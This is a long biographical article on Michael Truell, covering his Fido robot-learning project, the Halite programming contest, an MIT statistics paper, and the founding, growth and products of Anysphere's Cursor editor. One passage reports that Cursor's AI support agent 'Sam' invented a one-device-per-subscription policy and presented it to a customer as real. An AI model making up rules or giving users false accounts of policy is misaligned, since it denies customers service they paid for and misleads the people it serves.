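# Michael Truell: his career from MIT to Anysphere, Cursor and SpaceX

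## Early research, programming contests and study at MIT, to 2021

Michael Truell, born in September 2000, is an American programmer who co-founded the company Anysphere in 2022 and ran it as chief executive. Its main product, Cursor, became one of the fastest-growing software products on record by annualised revenue (current revenue multiplied up to a full year). Cursor was a code editor, a program for writing, searching and running code. Anysphere built it as a fork of Microsoft's VS Code, meaning a separate product made from a copy of that editor's open source code. The main addition was a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of either on request. At its simplest, the model predicted what the user was about to type. Later versions of Cursor offered coding agents, language models that carry out a programming task in many steps, editing files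 and running commands themselves. From October 2025 Anysphere also had its own coding models, called Composer.

SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November. Truell is now reportedly a senior vice president in SpaceX's AI division, which makes the Grok models. Years earlier, while still at school, he helped build a robot controller and run a large programming contest.

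### Fido

Truell grew up in New York City and attended Horace Mann School, a private school in the Bronx. He began programming at 11 to make his own mobile games, according to *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His first substantial project was Fido, a robot control system that started as a plan for a robot dog. He and a schoolmate, Joshua Gruenstein, wrote it up in 2016. Truell did more of the software and Gruenstein more of the hardware.

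To make a robot follow a line on the floor, a programmer would normally write out the rules for doing so. Fido's user wrote no rules. The user watched the robot act and rewarded it according to how well it had done, and the robot had to work out the task from the rewards alone. The general name for this is reinforcement learning, and Fido used a form of it called Q-learning. Write Q(s, a) for the program's estimate of how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. After each action the program corrects that estimate:

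Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and "max" picks the best action a′ available there. The number α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets how much future reward counts relative to present reward.

In the simplest version, discrete Q-learning, Q is a table with one cell for every pair of situation and action. Each reward changes only one cell, so a robot that has learned that a motor speed of 40 works well has learned nothing about 41. The robot may need thousands of rewards. A computer can provide that many, but a person training a robot at home will give up long before then.

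Truell and Gruenstein's *Fido* replaced the table with a neural network joined to a wire-fitted interpolator. The network takes in the sensor readings and puts out a few candidate actions, each with a predicted reward. The interpolator fits a smooth surface through those points, so a reward for one action also changes the predictions for similar actions. The surface's highest point is always one of the candidates, so the robot can find its best action without a search. Fido also chose its actions partly at random, so that it kept trying actions other than the one with the highest predicted reward.

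Truell and Gruenstein tested Fido first in simulation and then on three robots. One steered by turning its two driven wheels at different speeds. Another had three wheels that let it move in any direction, and ran on a five-dollar Raspberry Pi Zero computer. The third was an arm with three joints. The same code ran on all of them, and they reported that Fido learned every task, in simulation and in hardware.

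They also claimed that their changes made Q-learning three times faster and four times better. "Three times faster" presumably means that a robot needed about a third as many rewards, but "four times better" could mean several things. They said they could train Fido to follow a line in less time than it took them to program a robot to do it.

Fido won a $2,000 Second Award at the International Science and Engineering Fair, an annual competition for school students, and a $1,500 second award from the physics laboratory CERN. Truell and Gruenstein wrote the learning code from scratch in C++ and released it as a free library. Truell still displays the library alongside Cursor on the code-sharing site GitHub, where his username is truell20. More than 450 users have starred it, about twice as many as have starred the better-known project that came next.

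### Halite

That project was Halite, an online programming contest that Truell built with Benjamin Spector, another Horace Mann student. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, sponsored it, and the first season opened in autumn 2016. Entrants wrote and uploaded bots, programs that play the game. The bots played one another on the contest's servers for three months, and whoever led the table at the end won. In *The Design and Implementation of Modern Online Programming Competitions*, Spector and Truell (2017) described how the contest worked and what they thought others could learn from it.

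Two to six bots play on a rectangular grid whose edges wrap around, so a piece that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Each bot starts with one piece and tries to drive the others off the map. Every turn, each bot receives the full state of the game and orders each of its pieces to stay still or move one square in one of four directions. All the moves happen at once. A piece that stays still gains strength at a rate, called "production", that depends on the square it stands on. A piece that moves leaves behind a piece of strength zero, which holds the square. Taking an unowned square uses up as much strength as that square has, so a weak square with high production is valuable, while a strong one with low production may never be worth taking.

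When pieces of different owners meet or stand side by side, each loses strength equal to its opponent's. Every piece deals its full damage before taking any, so a piece of strength 100 that arrives beside three enemies of strength 30 destroys all three and survives with 10. Two friendly pieces that move onto the same square merge, but strength is capped at 255, so merging two pieces of 200 loses 145. A good bot had to keep its pieces still long enough to grow but move them to the border before they hit the limit.

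Spector and Truell had five rules for designing such a game. A newcomer should be able to understand it and set it up in under ten minutes. It should look good, partly because an attractive site keeps visitors from leaving. It should take little computing to run, since a contest may involve hundreds of thousands of games or more. Nobody should be able to solve it, because a contest is ruined once someone finds a simple winning strategy. Finally, entrants should always have something left to improve. The last rule was the hardest to meet, and they changed the game several times over about a year of development to meet it.

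For the fourth rule, Spector and Truell estimated how many different sets of orders a player could give in a single turn. Each piece has five possible orders, and on the largest map, 50 squares by 50, a player may own nearly all of the 2,500 squares. That allows roughly 5²⁵⁰⁰ sets of orders. They put the figure on the order of 10¹⁷⁴³, far too many for any program to check every one.

The contest's servers also had to compile and run code written by strangers. A malicious entry might read a rival's program, use up a machine's memory or send data out over the network. The designers rejected virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, as too slow. They rejected chroot jails, an old Unix method of confining a program to one part of the file system, as insecure. They chose Docker containers, which isolate a program and the files it needs while sharing the host's operating system. Each container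 kept a bot away from the other bots and the game itself, limited its use of processor and memory, and cut off its network access. The servers also compiled the code inside containers. Spector and Truell knew of no security problem during the contest, but they added that players had shown little interest in winning by subversion, so the defences may never have faced a serious attack.

They had not planned for what players called the "non-aggression pact". In the last weeks of the season, some entrants worked out that a bot does better in a game with several players if it never attacks first. Against an ordinary bot, holding back does it almost no harm, because very little happens in any one turn. When two bots in the same game both follow the rule, they leave each other alone until they are among the last survivors, and each can use its whole strength against everyone else. Each new bot that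 adopted the rule therefore helped the bots already following it. The pact spread rapidly in the final days and disrupted the rankings. None of the five design rules deals with a strategy like this, which did not solve the game but depended on what other entrants were doing.

Spector and Truell reported more than 1,600 finishers in the contest's first season. Biographies of Truell give a figure of more than 10,000 contestants, which covers three seasons. Over 80 per cent of first-season users built on the starter code the organisers supplied in Python, Java and C++. Because the whole project was open source, entrants also wrote starter code for 11 more languages.

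Halite also seems to have won Truell a $10,000 prize mentioned in profiles. Goel and Rollet (2026), in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, a profile for Business Insider, wrote that the game won him that sum from "a top math association". This was most likely the Cutler-Bell Prize, which two computing organizations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA), give to students in their last year of high school. *ACM and CSTA Announce 2017-2018 Cutler-Bell Prize Student Winners* (2018) lists Spector and Truell as joint winners, and CSTA includes them in its list of past winners. The announcement does not give an amount, but each winner received $10,000 in the prize's first year (ACM, 2016). It is unclear whether the two joint winners each received that much or shared it.

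### MIT, Google and Neo Scholars

Truell then attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where, according to Goel and Rollet, he double-majored in computer science and mathematics. In the summer of 2019, after his first year, he interned at Google. Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on Truell's LinkedIn profile, described the work as language models for feed ranking, or choosing the order in which a user sees items in a feed. This is the earliest work on language models mentioned in his profiles.

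That summer he also met Ali Partovi, an early investor in Facebook and Airbnb who was looking for students to join Neo Scholars, his programme for young programmers. Partovi gave him a written coding test in the café of the Computer History Museum in California. According to Goel and Rollet, the test should have taken about an hour and Truell finished in under ten minutes. Partovi then asked Truell to set him a problem in return, took far longer over it, and produced a much messier sheet of paper. The story comes from Partovi, who later invested in Anysphere and so has an interest in telling it. Better evidence is that he marked Truell's name on his list of candidates at the time with a circled star, his sign for someone whose next project he would back whatever it was. Truell became one of the 30 or so Neo Scholars chosen each year, in 2020 according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Michael Truell?*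 (2026).

He was also trying out business ideas. One, which came to nothing, was a competitor to Zocdoc, a service for booking doctors' appointments. He cold-called doctors around the country to find out whether anybody wanted it. Claire Shorall, who helped run a startup course he attended, told Goel and Rollet that he asked her to sit beside him and criticise his technique.

### The Brownian motion tree paper

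At MIT, Truell worked on a statistical model of evolution. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Brownian Motion Tree Models Based on One Sample*, published by Truell, Hütter and colleagues in December 2021, presents a set of proofs about the model. Truell was the first author, and Caroline Uhler, an MIT professor, was the last.

Suppose a biologist knows the average body size of several living cat species and wants to reconstruct how they diverged. The model is a family tree with a common ancestor at the root and the living species at the tips. Along each branch, body size changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve is wider for longer branches. The biologist knows only the sizes at the tips and has to estimate the branch lengths from them. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the lengths that make the observed sizes most probable.

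With a single measurement per species, there are always more branches than data points. In many statistical models, this means the likelihood can rise without limit, so no best answer exists. Earlier work had shown that this model has a best answer with at least two samples, meaning two separate traits measured across all the species. The one-sample case was still open, and it matters because biologists often have only one sample.

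Truell and colleagues proved that a best answer also exists with one sample and that it is unique, except in coincidences of probability zero, such as two species having exactly the same measurement. They also showed that every unseen ancestor in the fitted tree is at zero distance from either the root or one of the living species. An ordinary hill-climbing search can get stuck on flat spots in the likelihood before it reaches the top, but a program can use this result to work through the possibilities piece by piece. The paper gives an exact method whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the tree.

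A second result covers the case where the shape of the tree is also unknown. Finding the best tree is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of species grows. With one sample, however, it takes only sorting and simple arithmetic. The best tree links the measurements in numerical order, with a zero included for the root, and the length of each link is the square of the difference between the two values it joins. For measurements of 6, −8 and 8, the order is −8, 0, 6, 8 and the lengths are 64, 36 and 4.

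The result is better read as an exact description of what maximum likelihood does with so little data, which is useful to anyone who uses the method, than as a literal evolutionary history. Such a chain would have one living species descending from another, which no biologist would believe.

### Whether he graduated

The paper is also relevant to whether Truell graduated from MIT, on which published profiles conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune that Truell dropped out. IBTimes UK reported that he left after his first year, in 2019. Goel and Rollet wrote that he co-founded Anysphere in 2022 "after graduating", and other biographies list a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics.

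The claim that he left in 2019 is almost certainly wrong. The December 2021 paper lists an MIT email address for him and the same two MIT affiliations as Uhler. Authors sometimes keep the affiliation under which they did the work, so this does not prove that he was still a student that month, but a student who had left after two semesters would be an unlikely first author on such a paper. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, Truell drops out in one paragraph and finishes his first year before the Google internship in another. The IBTimes UK article, which cites Fortune and follows it closely, may have mistakenly combined the two.

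It is less clear whether Truell completed a degree. MIT News lists him as "Michael Truell '21" and his three co-founders as '22, but a class year doesn't prove that someone graduated. He won a prize for students finishing high school in 2018, so a normal four-year course would have made him '22 too. The earlier class year suggests he was due to finish early.

Yet MIT's *Commencement 2021* (2021), the graduation programme covering degrees from September 2020 to June 2021, does not list Truell in its index. It does list Gruenstein, his partner on Fido, with a degree dated February 2021. The programme could have missed a late addition. MIT (2021) said the names on the ceremony's website were those on the degree list as of 28 May.

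A degree awarded in September 2021 would reconcile most of this evidence. MIT also confers degrees in September and prints them in the following summer's programme, so Truell would be class of '21, be missing from the 2021 programme and have graduated before Anysphere began. Only the word "dropping" in Fortune would remain unexplained, and Fortune (2026) had called him "just a few years out of MIT" in an earlier profile that March. He probably graduated, about a year ahead of his classmates, but this is inferred from a class year and a magazine profile, and confirming it would take an entry in MIT's degree records.

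## Founding Anysphere and choosing a product, 2021 to 2023

Truell founded Anysphere in early 2022 with three MIT classmates, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger. They had met while studying computer science and mathematics, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. Asif grew up in Pakistan, represented the country at the International Mathematical Olympiad and interned at IBM, where he worked on machine translation. Lunnemark had won medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition, and worked at the payments company Stripe and the trading firm Jane Street. Sanger had worked at Google and the hedge fund Bridgewater, and run an AI consultancy.

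Truell became chief executive and Asif chief product officer. It is unclear why Truell got the top job, but his experience running Halite and cold-calling strangers about a business idea may have helped. Lunnemark left in October 2025 to found Integrous Research.

### Academia, a job or a company

In 2021 the four were wondering whether to pursue their interest in AI by doing research at a university, joining a big existing AI effort or starting something of their own. Truell listed these options in a June 2025 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted.

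A university was the natural place for such work while AI had little use outside the laboratory. Truell told Newton, in *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding* (2025), that the only AI the founders had encountered as consumers was recommendation systems, such as those behind news feeds. Two things persuaded them that AI was becoming more widely useful.

One was research on scaling laws, which OpenAI published in 2020. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how a language model's errors fall as its size, training data and computing power grow. The founders concluded that AI would keep improving even if nobody had another good idea. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team* (2024), an interview with all four founders, Sanger recalled Truell asking him why scaling alone wouldn't bring massive gains. Sanger went through anger and denial before he accepted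 that it might, and later wore a T-shirt with the charts and formulas on it. In June 2022, Sanger bet that an AI model would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the summer of 2024. Asif thought he was delusional, but Google DeepMind's system came within a point of gold.

The other was GitHub Copilot. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a test version in June 2021. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next one to three lines. All four founders were using Vim, an old text-based editor, and Sanger switched to VS Code just to try it. Lunnemark noticed that a wrong suggestion did little harm, since typing another character brought up a new one. Truell called Copilot the first product with AI at its core that they had found useful, and said it showed them they could do useful work in AI without a doctorate.

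This counted against academia but not against a job at an AI company. Truell came closest to explaining that choice on Lenny's Podcast (*Michael Truell*, 2025). He said plenty of people were talking about making models, but hardly anyone was picking one kind of office work and asking what it would look like as the models improved. The founders planned to choose such a field and build the program people would use for that work. They would watch where the AI helped and where users had to correct it, then use what they learned to improve the product and eventually the models.

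### Mechanical engineering and encrypted messaging

Truell and his co-founders knew and loved programming, but they decided against building tools for programmers. Truell said in a 2026 keynote that they had thought there was "no room", because large companies and well-funded laboratories were already building such tools (Lake, 2026, *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline*). He told Y Combinator that they chose mechanical engineering instead, partly because it looked "sleepy and uncompetitive".

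The founders planned to build a Copilot for computer-aided design (CAD), the software engineers use to draw parts in three dimensions. WordSpike's *Cursor CEO* (2025), an automatic summary of another Y Combinator interview, describes how the team converted an engineer's actions into method calls, which are written commands with settings attached. A metal plate with a hole in it might become three commands: sketch a rectangle, give it a thickness, and cut a circle through it. A language model can then learn to predict the next command, much as Copilot predicted the next line of code. The founders trained models with 10 billion parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training.

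The founders had to train their own models because existing ones were of little use for CAD, and they soon ran short of data. The internet holds few three-dimensional models of parts and even fewer records of the steps that produced them, and it was hard to get such files from the companies that had them. Programming has none of these problems, as Truell pointed out to Newton years later. Code is text, which language models handle best, a great deal of it is public, and a computer can run it to see whether it works.

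The founders also didn't know the field. They had friends who were mechanical engineers, and some of the founders had worked on robots, as Truell had with Fido, but none had worked as a mechanical engineer. Truell compared their position to the story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part of the animal and misjudges the whole. They had to rely on what other people told them about using a CAD tool, whereas they could later test every Cursor feature on their own work.

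Meanwhile two of Truell's co-founders were working on a messaging system with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. That project failed too. Summify's *Michael Truell*, an automatic summary of the Y Combinator interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, attributes the early failures to poor market fit or to trade-offs in the technology, but it is unclear which explanation applies to which project.

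It is also unclear whether any single event made the founders stop. Truell's accounts don't mention a failed launch or a test that the CAD models failed. He said the team was growing desperate because its first ideas had not succeeded, and that its members realised they did not want to spend their lives on mechanical engineering. The idea may therefore have been reasonable but a poor fit for this team. Y Combinator's *Cursor CEO* (2025), the podcast listing for the interview that WordSpike summarised, calls the CAD project "promising", while Truell told Newton that it was "a very ill-fitted decision".

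Contrary Research adds that the founders came to see the market as stagnant. A similar quality, its small number of competitors, had attracted them to it. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a field has few competitors because others have overlooked it or because data is scarce and customers are slow to change.

Truell said in one interview that this episode lasted four months, and in others that it lasted about six. Either way, it probably included April 2022, when Anysphere raised its first $400,000. Contrary Research describes that money as funding for a code editor, but the founders were most likely still working on CAD, so the investors were probably backing the team or the earlier idea. Ali Partovi, who had wanted to back Truell since 2019, wrote one of the company's first cheques. The money had to last four founders about 18 months. According to *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of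 Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, Truell paid himself nothing for the first few years.

### The turn to programming

The founders still faced competition from GitHub Copilot when they returned to programming in mid-2022. GitHub opened it to all developers that June, but the founders now thought less of it. Asif said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the models were visibly improving while Copilot stayed the same, and that he kept waiting for new features that never came. According to Contrary Research, Copilot lacked a view of the whole project and could not coordinate changes across files until late 2024. Changing what a function expects in one file can require corrections in every other file that uses it, and a tool that only completes the current line leaves most of that work to the programmer.

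Truell had a broader complaint. He thought the people working on such tools were building useful things without enough ambition. He and Asif made these criticisms after they had become Copilot's competitors, and Copilot had only just left testing in mid-2022, so it was early to call it stagnant. But Copilot took two years to handle several files at once, which suggests they were right that there was room for a competitor.

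Other companies were training models to write software from start to finish, perhaps with the AI making all the decisions. Truell told Lenny's Podcast that the models of the time had "massive issues" and could not be left to do everything, and that he and his co-founders also wanted people to keep control of what they were making. They aimed for a tool that did far more than complete a line of code but left the programmer in charge.

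They began with small projects. One was a tool for financial professionals who work in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. Another was an attempt to use language models for static analysis (checking code for faults without running it). In late 2022, they got early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. The access probably came through OpenAI's accelerator programme for young companies, in which Anysphere took part.

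Truell called the improvement over earlier models enormous. It convinced the founders that all programming would soon be done through such models, and that a tool for one narrow task would be too small. The founders had given up on CAD around the middle of 2022 but started on Cursor itself only at the end of the year, which explains dates that otherwise seem to conflict.

### Extension, new editor or fork

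They could have built Cursor, like Copilot, as an extension that users install inside VS Code. An extension takes the least work to build and lets users keep the editor they know, but it can change only the parts of the editor that VS Code opens to extensions. Truell expected AI to change what programmers saw on the screen and how they worked, and he didn't want Microsoft to decide which of those changes Anysphere could make. According to WordSpike, he was also thinking of the trouble GitHub had getting VS Code modified for Copilot. Microsoft owns both GitHub and VS Code, so a startup could expect even less influence.

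The founders therefore wrote their own editor, using some open source components. This gave them full control, but in addition to building the AI features, they had to rebuild features programmers already had. A modern editor has to support many programming languages, let users jump from a function's name to its definition, mark errors, and provide a built-in command line and a way to work on code on a remote server.

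Truell said in his keynote that they built the prototype in about two weeks at the end of 2022. After about five weeks they were using Cursor full-time instead of their old editors, and they released it about three months after writing the first line of code.

The first users' feedback then led them to start again from a fork of VS Code. This let Anysphere change any part of the editor, including parts that no extension can reach. The fork came with the language support, navigation and command line that the founders had been writing themselves. It was also familiar to VS Code users, who could bring their settings and extensions with them. Truell compared the fork to the many browsers built on Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome.

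Because Cursor was a fork of VS Code, which Microsoft keeps improving, Anysphere regularly had to move its changes onto the newest version. Such work generally gets harder as the two programs become more different. Cursor also depended on code maintained by Microsoft, the owner of its main competitor.

Contrary Research reports that the founders forked VS Code "instead of building a new IDE from scratch" (an IDE, or integrated development environment, combines a code editor with other programming tools). Truell has contradicted this more than once. He described the hand-built editor at length on Lenny's Podcast, and in another interview, quoted in Buteau's *lessons from michael truell*, he said "we built everything from scratch to begin with".

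The hand-built editor seems to have been a detour. Truell's argument about control is a good reason to reject an extension, but not a fork, which gave Anysphere nearly the same control for much less work. But the founders learned from users within months that they had chosen wrongly.

### The launch and the first revenue

Cursor came out in March 2023. Truell said the version they built in three months "wasn't very good". According to Summify, the first version had early code suggestions and a "universal remote" for AI commands, presumably one place in the editor to type instructions to the model. It used other companies' models. Tab, the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and not just the rest of the line, was added in March 2024. Asif said it took several attempts to get a model that could edit existing code well.

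Truell said in the keynote that the first two people to try the program disliked it. A few others began to use it every day, and the founders revised it to meet their own needs and those of this small group. The founders had expected to build for a couple of hundred people for a long time, so the interest after the public launch surprised them.

Even so, growth felt slow. The number of users rose by a fairly steady percentage each month, but from a small base. The founders spent another nine to twelve months revising Cursor before they felt it had found its market. WordSpike reports that they judged progress by the number of paying customers who used the AI four or five days a week. This is a stricter test than counting sign-ups, which would include people who tried Cursor once and left.

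Business Insider's profile reports that Anysphere reached $1 million in recurring subscription revenue "within 12 months". This probably means within a year of Cursor's launch, since Cursor had barely launched a year after the company's founding in early 2022. That reading also fits Summify's account, in which annualised revenue was $1 million at the start of 2024.

In October 2023 TechCrunch reported, in *Anysphere raises $8M from OpenAI to build an AI-powered IDE*, that the company had closed an $8 million seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. The OpenAI Startup Fund led the round. Truell told TechCrunch that the company's mission for the next several years was to make programming "an order of magnitude faster, more fun and creative". Individual investors included Arash Ferdowsi, a co-founder of Dropbox, and Nat Friedman, who was chief executive of GitHub when it introduced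 Copilot.

Some profiles omit this round. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, called the $60 million that Anysphere raised in 2024 its "initial" funding, although the company had already raised money at least twice.

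## Running Cursor as it grew, 2023 to 2025

Anysphere ended 2023 with fewer than ten employees. In a Wall Street Journal profile, *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?*, Au-Yeung (2025) writes that the founders "lived like monks" that year and resisted hiring outsiders. Two years later the company had about 250 employees, and investors valued it at $29.3 billion.

Anysphere spent almost nothing on marketing in 2024, and programmers mostly heard about Cursor from one another. Kyle Cesmat, an engineering manager at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had to look Truell up on LinkedIn to reach the company. His first contact at Anysphere was a temporary assistant.

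### Funding and revenue

The company announced its first large funding round, of $60 million, in Cursor's post *Series A and Magic*, where it also claimed more than 40,000 customers. Reports date the round anywhere from May to August 2024. Garfinkle's *Cursor's crossroads* (2026) gives June, while SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere reportedly raises $100M for its AI-driven Cursor code editor* (2024) implies August. The dates may differ because companies often announce a round weeks after agreeing to it.

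Reports of the next round also differ. In December 2024, SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch, reported a $100 million round at a $2.4 billion valuation. McKay gave slightly higher figures in *Anysphere Raises $105M for AI Coding Assistant Cursor, Reaching $2.5B Valuation*. Garfinkle counted three rounds totaling $3.3 billion in 2025, which is correct only if this round is included, so the news probably leaked in December and became official in January.

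The later funding rounds are clearer. Bloomberg covered the June round in *Anysphere, Now Valued at $9.9 Billion, Breaks AI Revenue Records* (2025) and the November round in *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025). The company confirmed the November figures in Cursor's *Past, Present, and Future*. Entrepreneur took its revenue figure for March 2025 from Bloomberg.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Source |
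|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | $60 million | $400 million | | Cursor, SiliconANGLE |
| October 2024 | | | $48 million | SiliconANGLE |
| Around January 2025 | $105 million | $2.5 billion | $100 million | McKay |
| March 2025 | | | $200 million | Entrepreneur |
| June 2025 | $900 million | $9.9 billion | $500 million | Bloomberg |
| November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | Bloomberg, Cursor |

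Garfinkle put the last two revenue milestones in May and October, a month before the company announced them.

Entrepreneur wrote that Cursor reached $100 million "in a year". That is roughly right counting from the beginning of 2024, when annualised revenue was about $1 million, but it took 22 months from the launch in March 2023. That was still faster than the messaging company Slack, which took two and a half years, and Dropbox, which took four, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Many of those who call Cursor the fastest-growing product ever are its own investors, but the comparison with other companies largely supports them.

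Anysphere's total revenue for 2025 must have been much less than the $1 billion, because revenue was growing so fast during the year. Interpolating between the figures in the table gives $500 million to $600 million. The company was losing money, according to Au-Yeung's sources, and one large cost was access to other companies' models. In December, Nolan (2025) reported that Truell was concentrating on new features and had no plans to take the company public.

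### From predicted edits to parallel agents

Tab, a feature from March 2024, used the programmer's latest changes to suggest the next edit. If someone added a setting to a function, Tab could suggest the matching change further down the file, and the programmer could press a key to accept it and move to the next edit. Truell told Garfinkle that guiding users through these jumps was one reason the founders wanted their own editor.

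For longer rewrites, Cursor used a different technique, which Anysphere called speculative inference. A language model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so reproducing a long file with a few changes is slow. But a model can check many tokens at once, and most of the new file will match the old one. Cursor therefore used the existing code as a guess at the model's output. The model accepted matching code in large chunks and wrote token by token only where its output differed.

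The model also needed the right code as context. Cursor built a searchable index of each project and selected code for the model based on the open file and the position of the user's cursor. Users could add other files themselves.

In 2024 Cursor added a coding agent that could search the project by itself, run commands, and read any errors and try again. Programmers using Tab approve a few lines at a time, but with an agent they may wait several minutes and then have to review changes to a dozen files.

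Programmers can use that wait to start a second agent, but two agents editing the same files will overwrite each other's work. Cursor 2.0, released in October 2025, solved this by giving each agent its own copy of the project, either on a remote machine or in a git worktree, a separate folder managed by the version-control program git. The programmer could then compare the results and merge the good ones. The release had a built-in browser in which agents could test the web applications they made, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025). It also introduced Composer.

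Oskar Schulz, the company's president, told Garfinkle that 95 per cent of Cursor's users were using agents by March 2026. He added that the editor, which the founders had gone to great trouble to own, "isn't the right form factor anymore" when a programmer can produce ten times more code.

Anysphere bought three companies during this change, each for a different reason. In November 2024 it bought Supermaven, which made a code-completion tool. Supermaven's team joined Anysphere to work on code completion there, and Anysphere shut down Supermaven's own product about a year later. In July 2025 it bought Koala, which sold software for managing customer relationships. Anysphere had no use for that software but wanted Koala's engineers, who formed a team to meet the demands of large corporate customers.

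In December 2025, Anysphere agreed to buy Graphite, which made tools for code review, the step in which a colleague checks a change before it joins the main program. Graphite let programmers build further changes on top of one that was still awaiting approval. Agents had made code easier to write, but someone still had to check it. Anysphere had already released an automatic reviewer, Bugbot, in July 2025.

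### Hiring and work trials

Truell found some of his first employees among Cursor's users. The company ran a Discord chat server where people reported bugs and compared ways of working. In the keynote quoted by Lake, he said "We actually hired many members" of the server. These recruits already knew the product, and the founders could judge them by their bug reports and suggestions before any interview.

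He also searched GitHub and X for good engineers. As the company grew, he and his colleagues flew around the world to persuade people who had already turned them down. They pursued Schulz, a former MIT classmate, for more than a year.

Candidates then did a work trial of several days at the San Francisco office. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, which drew on four former employees, says candidates sat at a desk with a company laptop, ate lunch with the team and completed projects on a frozen copy of Cursor's code. Truell explained on a podcast in November 2025 that the trial "gives us a lot of signal on the raw technical skills" the work requires. This is plausible, since a few days of work on a real program test things that an hour of puzzles cannot, including whether colleagues like working with the candidate.

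Critics object that candidates worked without pay. Someone claiming to be a former interviewee called the trials "exploitative and unethical" on Reddit. One former employee recalled a late-night email asking them to come in at nine the next morning for a series of coding projects. The former employee also described a management candidate who spent a month on trial and met almost everyone in the company, after which the team rejected them because it thought it could find someone better.

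The frozen code suggests that Anysphere wasn't using trials to get free work on its product, but a candidate could still lose a month's pay. Long unpaid trials also favour people with savings and no other job, which has nothing to do with technical skill. Anysphere could have kept nearly all the benefit Truell described while paying candidates for their time.

### The support bot and the pricing change

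In April 2025 some users found that opening Cursor on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to the support address and got a reply from "Sam" saying that each subscription covered only one device, as a security measure. Sam was an AI program that had made up the rule.

The user posted the answer on Reddit. Programmers routinely work on several machines, and other users began announcing that they had cancelled their subscriptions. About three hours later a Cursor employee replied that no such policy existed, as Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica. Truell then apologised on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He said a change to make logins more secure had probably caused the fault, that the user had received a refund, and that the company would now label AI replies to support emails. The earlier replies had carried a human name and no warning that they came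 from an AI, so customers had little reason to doubt them.

The second failure was a pricing change that cost users money. Cursor's $20-a-month Pro plan had included 500 fast requests, however much computing each one took. That suited short questions, but an agent's long task could cost Anysphere at least ten times as much as a simple request. In mid-June 2025 the company replaced the 500 requests with $20 worth of use at the prices the model makers charged. Many users didn't understand the new limit. Some used up their allowance in a few requests and then found extra charges on their bills.

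Customers complained on Reddit and X, and on 4 July Truell published an apology. He said the company had handled the change badly, offered refunds for unexpected charges since 16 June and promised clearer notice in future. Anysphere kept the new pricing. This was reasonable, since a flat price would have lost more money the more people used agents, but the company had failed to tell customers plainly what they were buying.

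### What Truell expects to replace code

Truell gave his fullest account of the future of programming on Lenny's Podcast in May 2025. According to *Michael Truell on Cursor and the World After Code*, a set of notes on the interview, he rejected two common predictions. One was that engineers would keep writing today's programming languages in text editors, which he thought underestimated how much AI models would improve. The other was that people would type requests into a chat window and an AI engineering department would build the software. He thought a text box was too imprecise for that, because people need to point at the exact thing they want changed.

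Truell expected code to gradually become more like pseudocode, a short, readable description of what a program does. For example, an online shop's program might contain the line "if the order is over $50, charge no postage", and the shop's owner could change the 50 without seeing the underlying code. People would still decide what to build and how it should work, a skill that Lenny's Newsletter summarised as "taste".

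On The Verge's Decoder podcast in August 2025, Truell told Newton that he expected slower change than people who believe superintelligence is imminent, and that amateurs were not Cursor's main audience. When Au-Yeung asked him that autumn about programmers' fears for their jobs, he said that "we are so far away from anything that looks like coding going away". He had a commercial reason to say so, since his customers were professional programmers, but he had also staked the company on programmers still being needed.

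In December 2025 Truell warned against vibe coding, in which the user asks an AI to build something and never looks at the code. He compared it to putting up the walls and roof of a house without knowing what is under the floorboards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*). He thought this was fine for a quick game or website, but that in a larger program, as people keep building on code nobody has checked, eventually "things start to kind of crumble".

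Still, his company was making that kind of programming easier. In its 2024 funding post, it had promised a tool that would "one day write all the world’s software", and in the June 2026 keynote Truell said users should be able to hand whole projects to agents for days and come back to finished, tested work. This is close to the AI engineering department he had rejected 13 months earlier. He may have changed his mind as agents improved, but he doesn't seem to have explained how people would keep the precise control he had called necessary.

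Truell has said little in public about the wider risks of AI or about regulation. His warnings have mostly concerned the quality of software.

### Whether programming became ten times faster

In October 2023, Truell aimed to make programming "an order of magnitude", or ten times, faster within several years. Some users told Au-Yeung that AI tools could make certain engineers that productive. Testimonials on the company's website describe smaller gains and are not always consistent. One customer reported over 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each on average more than twice as large, and concluded that it was shipping about 50 per cent more code. The increases in number and size would together mean about 150 per cent more code.

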